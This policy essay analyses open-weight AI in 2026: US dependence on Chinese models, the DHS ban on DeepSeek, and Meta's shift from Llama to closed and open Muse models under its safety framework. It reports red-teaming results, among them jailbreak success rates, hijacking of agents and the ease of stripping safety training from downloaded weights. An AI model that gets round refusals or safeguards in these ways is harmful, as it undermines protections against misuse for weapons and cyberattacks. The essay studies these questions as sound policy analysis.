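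The comparison fails in one important way, because a company that runs an open model itself keeps control of its copy. If Beijing banned all further releases tomorrow, Airbnb's copy of Qwen would still work, and neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government could switch it off, change its answers or read its data. A customer of a closed model lacks this protection, because its supplier can raise the price, withdraw the model or close the account. In this respect, a company that runs Chinese weights itself depends less on China than a company that rents Claude depends on Anthropic.

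That independence is worth less over time because users of open models depend on new releases. A frozen model falls behind within months, and users can't easily produce an equally good successor from the weights alone. A company could switch to another developer's model, but the committees say replacing one can take months because the company has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. If Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai stopped releasing open models, users would be inconvenienced but could turn to its competitors, whereas an order from Beijing could stop all four at once.

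Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how likely this is. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for AI that is secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. They also note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, much as Meta's Llama licence did.

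China gets some leverage when American companies use its open models, but mostly it could only make them spend a few months switching, and doing so would drive them away for good. The leverage also depends on the lack of a good alternative. A company that can switch to an American open model of similar quality has little to fear from China, which is the best argument for having such models.

### Supporting, restricting or competing

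The *AI Action Plan* aimed to create that alternative. It called for leading open models "founded on American values" and let each developer decide whether to release its weights. The government would help mainly by giving startups and universities better access to computing power. The plan also told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and party talking points. American companies have since released much stronger open models, but it is hard to say how much the plan contributed. In November 2026 the House committees still found that the country lacked an open model competitive on both price and performance, and their first recommendation was to build one. Amazon released Ergo less than two weeks later.

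The government has also begun to restrict Chinese models in its own offices. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. The public learned of this only in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) explains that the order exempts the agencies' national security systems but covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and private companies can still use DeepSeek for other purposes.

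TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* lists the department's reasons, including DeepSeek's servers in China, the chance that Chinese authorities could read American data, and flaws in its iPhone app. These are good reasons to ban the app, but they don't apply to a contractor running the weights on American servers. The hijacking results would have been a better argument against that use. The order names only DeepSeek, so it does not stop an agency from buying a product built on Qwen or Kimi, which may have similar problems. A rule that set security tests for models from any source would be harder to write but would cover more of the danger.

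Just Security published a proposal that goes further, calling for both more evidence about the risks of Chinese models and direct action to weaken the companies that make them.

Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models. He argued in the August essay that a ban would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power in fewer companies, and that American open models should win by being the best. To make that possible, he wants the government to loosen the limits on training data and protect distillation. Nolan (2026) observes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta's return to openness gives it a political argument for government support. These changes would suit Meta, but Zuckerberg's case against a ban doesn't depend on them. A ban on private use would be hard to enforce because anyone can rename the files, and it would take a cheap tool from American companies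 while foreign competitors kept it.

His position is weaker for government systems that hold sensitive data, where using a slightly worse model is better than risking a hijacked agent. Keeping certain models out of those systems does not stop American developers from competing elsewhere.

### If Chinese developers use Meta's model

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wants the United States to be the centre of open AI development. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Wang nevertheless expects developers in China to use the new model and welcomes foreign adoption of its principles.

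Chinese use of American models fits with countering China only if "countering" means gaining influence. Chinese developers who built on an American model would start from its defaults and perhaps look to Meta for the next version. But they would have to retrain it to satisfy Chinese censors before offering it to the public, which would remove many of the political values it was supposed to spread.

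If countering China means keeping a technical lead, welcoming Chinese users works against it, because they would get the benefit of Meta's training for free. The effect is probably small in this case. Chinese developers already had Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Lambert ranked above Muse Spark Open, so they had little to gain from Meta's model and little reason to adopt it. A stronger model would attract more of them, which would increase the influence Wang hopes for, but they would also learn more from it. Muse Wonder would offer the most influence and the most technical help, and Meta has so far kept it to itself.

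## Why Meta closed its best models and reopened others

Meta gave away its strongest model on the day Zuckerberg published his 2024 letter. In October 2026 it released two major models within three days and let people download only the weaker one. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that he might hold a model back for safety. He had also written that Meta could afford openness because it did not sell access to its models, but Meta now sells that access. Safety and money are both plausible reasons for the change, though Meta has mostly talked about safety.

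### From Llama to Muse

The change began in the summer of 2025, after developers had largely ignored Llama 4. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta spent $14.3 billion that June on a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Wang's new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, took over Meta's most advanced models.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The Decoder took this to mean that Meta would probably stop releasing its most advanced models the way it had released Llama. Zuckerberg told investors the same day that Meta would keep sharing leading open models, but he gave two reasons for holding some back. He said the largest models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. He also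 expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised on Threads that the Muse family would include new open models. In June, Wang explained that early training had triggered warnings in high-risk areas, especially biology.

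On 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model, and published Zuckerberg's essay, in which he wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which had launched five days earlier as a closed model with no mention of open weights, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow within a few weeks, but they took more than nine weeks to arrive. In the meantime, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model.

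Meta released Muse Wonder and a version called Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them the company's most capable models. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder through Meta's programming interface, and subscribers to Meta's coding product get both. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. According to Kitson, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its strongest models, for reasons of safety and capability. Meta does not appear to have changed this practice since, and Muse Wonder was still closed in early December.

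### How Meta decides what to release

Meta published new release rules alongside Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the rules apply to its most advanced models whether Meta opens the weights, sells access or uses the models only in its own products.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. For each, Meta's staff and outside experts describe catastrophic outcomes and how a model might help cause them. They then test the model without its safeguards and assign one of three ratings.

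- Moderate or lower: the model could not substantially contribute to any of these scenarios. Meta may release it without special protections against them.
- High: releasing the model could substantially contribute to at least one scenario. Meta may release it only with tested safeguards that bring the remaining risk down to moderate or lower.
- Critical: the model could be dangerous even while Meta is still developing it, or it would make a scenario possible that nothing else would, and Meta cannot reduce the risk for the kind of release it plans. Meta must then also limit further development.

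The rating depends partly on how Meta plans to release the model. If it plans to publish the weights, its testers must assume that attackers will retrain the model, and must do some retraining themselves to estimate how dangerous it could become. A model could therefore be acceptable on Meta's servers, where filters and monitoring work, but unacceptable as a download.

The cybersecurity rules are fairly precise. Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten tries at each. If the model's success rate stays below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. That is a low bar for a capable model to clear. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

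1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

which reaches 75 per cent when *p* is only about 13 per cent. Above that line the model gets harder tests. It rates high if, for example, it can break into a simulated company network from start to finish, within ten tries, without setting off an alarm.

The biology rules leave more to judgement. Meta says, for example, that a model rated high-risk before safeguards should respond safely to at least 80 per cent of the prompts in BioTIER, a set of hazardous biology questions, and to at least 40 per cent when testers use known tricks to get round its refusals. A model could answer more than half of the questions when tricked and still meet these example thresholds. Meta says it may demand more of riskier models.

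Meta also chose a strict baseline, under which a danger counts only if people could not achieve the same outcome with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. This is closer to Zuckerberg's old comparison with a search engine than to a comparison with rivals' open models, which would be an easier standard to meet. Meta does test comparable models and report their results, but under these rules the existence of an equally dangerous Chinese model does not justify releasing another.

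Wang, as chief AI officer, has the final say on releases, and he also runs the unit that builds the models. In the August essay, Zuckerberg proposed giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. That would be a real improvement on leaving the decision to Wang, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and so can replace the directors.

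By October Meta was using a successor, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta said Muse Spark Open had met the framework's thresholds for release.

### What the tests found

Meta tested Muse Spark before and after adding safeguards, and did the same for Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) give the results.

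| | Muse Spark (April 2026) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High |
| Cyber risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Remaining risk after safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Hacking puzzles solved per attempt (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
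| Hazardous biology prompts refused (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 97.7% |

The biology rating supports Wang's explanation. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would help people carry out one of its catastrophic scenarios. With safeguards, the model refused hazardous biology questions more reliably than the rivals Meta tested. But in a test of ordinary harmful requests, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over a conversation succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

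Meta had also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on steps that normally hold attackers back. One of them scored 56.3 on the biological steps, better than Muse Spark's 50.0, and matched its 92.0 on the practical work of carrying out an attack. Muse Spark scored higher on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. So when Meta kept Muse Spark closed because of biology, people could already download a model that did about as well on one of Meta's most relevant biology tests, though this did not matter under Meta's own strict baseline.

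Several of Muse Spark's protections work only while Meta runs the model, so they would not cover a downloaded copy. They include systems that detect people who repeatedly attempt misuse and track a user's behaviour over time. Meta extended these to outside developers when it began selling access to version 1.1.

This makes Muse Spark Open harder to explain. Despite its name, it is a different model from the one Meta withheld in April. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, and Lambert thinks it is that version with extra safety training, which lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point. Meta's model card, as he quotes it, describes this training as protection against misuse when the model runs "without system guardrails". Meta still advises anyone who uses the model in a product to add their own guardrails.

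Version 1.1 had rated high for biology before safeguards, and there is little reason to expect the newer 1.2 to know less. People who have the weights can usually undo extra safety training, and Meta made retraining easier by supporting it from the first day through TorchTitan, a training tool from the PyTorch project. Unsloth has already released a converted copy of the model, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, so Meta can no longer recall the weights.

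Meta did not say in its launch announcement why the model passed. It may have found that the new safeguards hold up under retraining, or that the open version is less capable in biology than its predecessors. Either would mean the model had become safer to release. Or the new framework, unlike the old one, may count what rivals have already released, which would mean Meta had changed the test.

Muse Glimmer was an easier decision. It has 30 billion weights, less than a twenty-fifth as many as Muse Spark Open, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* puts its chemical and biological risk at moderate or lower. Muse Wonder, by contrast, builds on a larger and stronger base model than Spark does, and Meta found that its skills carried over better to tasks it had not trained for. It would very probably also rate high for biological risk before safeguards.

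### Safety as the reason

If Meta decides mainly on safety, it should close models whose dangerous abilities it can control only on its own servers, and open those that are safe without such controls. It should also take longer to release models that need more safety work. Most of the record fits this pattern. Meta kept Muse Spark closed after finding a high biological risk, opened the weak Muse Glimmer at once, and spent nine weeks on Muse Spark Open, apparently including extra safety training.

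The timing in August fits less well. Meta publicly promised to open version 1.2 only five days after launching it as a closed model, and more than two months before announcing that the open version had met the release thresholds. A company that let test results decide would normally wait for them before making the promise. Meta could have broken the promise if the tests had gone badly, but doing so would have been embarrassing.

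Zuckerberg's safety condition is also older than Meta's interest in selling models. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that Meta might withhold a model whose capabilities had changed qualitatively. It would be unfair to call this reason a pretext just because it later became convenient. But safety doesn't explain why companies above a certain income need Meta's permission to use Muse Spark Open commercially, because income has nothing to do with whether someone might build a weapon.

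### Revenue, and the end of an old premise

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", as quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. This was slightly oversimplified even then, because Meta's licence let it ask large cloud companies for a share of what they earned by reselling Llama, as he had said that spring. But that income was trivial compared with Meta's advertising revenue, and the company had no paid interface of its own to protect.

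He had also said in the April 2024 podcast interview that the economics of openness would become trickier if the model itself became the product, because Meta would then be giving away what it sold. He did not think Meta was in that position yet.

Selling access to its models is now much closer to being Meta's business. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta might sell access to its next model instead of opening it. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it was already giving selected customers a private preview of a paid interface, and *Life After Llama* concluded that Meta was preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Meta opened the interface to outside developers in July, launched a coding product in August and began selling access to Muse Wonder in October. If it published Muse Wonder's weights, hosting companies could immediately sell the same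 model without having paid to train it.

A company seeking revenue should sell its newest model and give away older or smaller ones, which earn little and attract developers to its other products. Meta has done this. By the time it opened version 1.2, it had already replaced it with 1.3 and launched Muse Wonder. It also released the small Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use a model commercially.

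The larger model came with the Muse Model License, which Meta wrote itself. Lambert lists its main terms:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence from Meta.
- Users must accept Meta's list of banned uses.
- These conditions also apply to the model's outputs and to any altered versions.

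Companies can still use the model for internal research and applications. But the income limit covers any business with about $240 million or more in yearly revenue. This is far stricter than Llama 3.1's limit, which was aimed at a few giant competitors and affected only companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Lambert says other developers of open models use similar limits to get a share of the money when hosting companies resell their models. He also expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

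The licence puts conditions on learning from Muse's outputs, which is awkward for Zuckerberg because he argued in the August essay that models should be free to learn from anything they can observe. Lambert thinks the licence leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train on the model's answers. In 2024, by contrast, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama to improve other models.

Revenue explains the licence and the order of releases better than safety does. Still, advertising pays for most of what Meta does, so the company could afford to give Muse Wonder away. The old premise is weaker but still partly holds. Meta now loses something by opening its best model, and it has to decide whether the benefits are worth that loss.

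### Competition

Another common explanation is that companies open their models when they are behind and close them when they get ahead. A trailing company has little to sell and can hurt the leaders by giving away a similar model, while a leader would lose more by giving its models away.

This explanation fits Llama 3.1 in 2024 and Muse Wonder in 2026, but not the models in between. Meta closed Muse Spark even though it was then well behind its closed rivals at hacking. Meta also kept version 1.1 closed, although it advertised the model's low price and, according to Fortune (2026), the model trailed the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding benchmark in July.

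Meta's decisions are easier to explain if we compare each model with what people could already download for free. In April, Muse Spark roughly matched leading closed models on many of Meta's tests, so it was probably ahead of most open ones. By October, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were available and stronger than the model Meta opened, so Meta gave up less by publishing it then than it would have in April.

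This doesn't help distinguish competitive motives from safety motives. Once a stronger open model exists, releasing a weaker one loses the developer fewer sales and adds less danger. Executives might therefore have chosen the same week to publish whether they cared only about profit or only about marginal risk.

Other companies' choices are more informative, and they show that a company can keep its best model closed without being in the lead, as long as customers will pay for it. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing its weights, and that Alibaba said the model rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba, the most successful publisher of open models, had kept its largest "Max" models closed since early 2025, when it was clearly behind the American leaders. It sells them through its cloud business and gives away smaller ones. OpenAI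 similarly gives away gpt-oss, which was weaker than its best closed models.

Moonshot is an exception, since it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the strongest open model in the world. It is smaller and has no large cloud business or billions of users, and free weights are probably its cheapest way to get noticed abroad. Meta was in a similar position with developers in 2024, but it has more to sell them now.

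### Regulation

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a modest reason to open some models. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

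This exemption does not cover models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Llama 3.1 405B was thus at almost four times the threshold. By the same estimate, Muse Glimmer would stay under it unless Meta trained it on more than about 56 trillion tokens. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models. A model with Muse Wonder's abilities would almost certainly not qualify even if Meta published it.

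Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify either, regardless of how much compute its training used. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict commercial use or make some users obtain a separate licence, and the Muse Model License does both. Meta would have chosen different terms if it had wanted the exemption for this model. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence does meet the requirement, but Meta had other good reasons to pick the licence developers like best.

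European law therefore gives Meta no reason to open its best models and little reason to close them. Companies have to assess and reduce systemic risk in both open and closed models, though this is harder with open ones because anyone can alter the weights on their own machines. When Meta objected to European rules in the past, it excluded Europeans. The licences for Llama 3.2's image-reading models and for Llama 4 gave people and companies in the EU no right to use those models directly, while the rest of the world could download them. Meta could have released Muse Spark openly with the same restriction.

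Politics in Washington explains the August reopening better than it explains the closures. Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day as the essay, which asked for government help with American open models. Those requests would have been hard to take seriously if Meta had no current open model.

Money and competition together best explain which models Meta opens and when. Safety probably affected how long Muse Spark Open took, and it may have been decisive in April, when Meta's tests gave the company a good reason to keep Muse Spark closed. Wang's explanation would be much more convincing if Meta published the weights of a model that rated moderate or lower for every risk but that customers were eager to pay for.

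### The letter and the essay compared

Zuckerberg restated his case in August 2026 without mentioning the 2024 letter. The language is similar in places, but several of the old arguments are missing.

| Claim | 2024 letter | 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | Many people can inspect open models, which makes them safer | Kept for cybersecurity. Added: billions of users will scrutinise AI agents |
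| Search-engine comparison | Judge a model by what it adds to a quick search | Dropped |
| Balance of power | One argument for safety, which needs everyone to have similar models | Now the basis of all safety. Defenders may have better models |
| Access | Closing models will not keep them from China, because spies will steal them | Theft dropped. Export controls on chips supported |
| Leadership | An open ecosystem is how America stays ahead | Kept as one part of a plan that includes closed products, more energy and faster releases |
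| Business model | Meta can give models away because it does not sell access | Dropped. Meta will offer free versions and sell extra computing |
| Meta's own releases | Future Llama models will be open and the most advanced | "Some" open models |

The search-engine comparison was no longer useful because Meta's tests had found that Muse Spark might help with biological weapons in ways existing tools could not. Zuckerberg instead recommended controls on dangerous materials.

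The omission of the theft argument is more surprising, because nothing since 2024 has weakened it. But Meta would have trouble explaining why it closes its own models if it still claimed that closed weights will leak to China anyway. Zuckerberg now highly values a lead of a few months, which Meta can keep only by withholding its newest model.

Zuckerberg also discussed subjects he had left out of the letter, including AI systems that improve themselves and early government access to unfinished models. He promised users a private mode in which not even Meta could see what they told an agent.

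The most important change is who holds the model. In 2024 he wanted developers to have the weights, partly so that no supplier could alter a model, change its terms or cut them off. In the essay he mostly wants to let everyone use superintelligence through free or cheap products that Meta runs, and he treats open weights as one helpful way to spread AI. A small business that builds on Muse Wonder today depends on Meta in much the same way as the dependence on OpenAI that he warned against in the letter.

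### Keeping powerful models "for themselves"

Zuckerberg accepted in the essay that releasing capable models carries risks. But he wrote that, for the balance of power, "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading AI companies training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". In his view, this leads towards a single superintelligence that no other system can check, even if a company justifies it as responsible.

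Whether Muse Wonder fits this description depends on what it means to keep a model. In the plainest sense, Meta has not kept it for itself, since it began selling access on the day it announced the model and plans to put it into Muse, its AI agent. Zuckerberg seems to have been thinking of companies that use a powerful model privately, perhaps to build an even stronger one, while everyone else has only weaker ones.

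Meta can defend Muse Wonder on the essay's own terms. The company promised to spread AI widely and open some models, and it has done both. Customers can use Muse Wonder against other companies' AI systems, for instance to find flaws in code a rival model wrote. Meta is also now near the frontier, so one more company can check the others, which Zuckerberg considers healthy. Few people own the hardware to run a model this large, so a paid service may reach far more people than a download would.

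OpenAI and Anthropic could use this defence too, because they also sell access to powerful models and offer free versions. If selling access is enough, the warning applies only to models that companies have not released in any form, and it is no reason to publish weights. If selling access isn't enough, because the seller can still watch customers, raise prices or close accounts, the warning applies to Muse Wonder as well. Zuckerberg can't use the warning to set Meta apart from its rivals without also criticising his own company.

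Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026) raises the related objection that Zuckerberg's plan to distribute power could lead to an even more centralised platform, because personal superintelligence needs enormous infrastructure, which gets cheaper per user as it grows. His pricing proposal adds to the concern. Meta would offer free versions and sell extra computing by auction. It says the auction would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price, but a wealthy company could still buy much more computing than a person gets on the free plan.

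It is also unclear whether another company at the frontier makes anyone safer. A day after Muse Wonder's launch, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the launch ended any hope of the leading developers agreeing to slow down, because such an agreement fails if one of them refuses to take part. Forlini also questioned whether that hope had ever been realistic. Zuckerberg wrote that developers should coordinate if a self-improving AI showed signs of harmful behaviour. But he opposes policies that would delay American releases by even a month, so he would be encouraging companies to race until an emergency required them to cooperate.

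The scenario is hardest to rule out for models the public has never seen. A company can sell one model while using a stronger one internally, and outsiders have no good way to tell. Under Meta's framework, the company is to report the risks of internal use to the relevant authorities where it considers this appropriate. If Meta published at least a summary of each report, with the date it began using the model, people could judge how long it keeps its best systems to itself.
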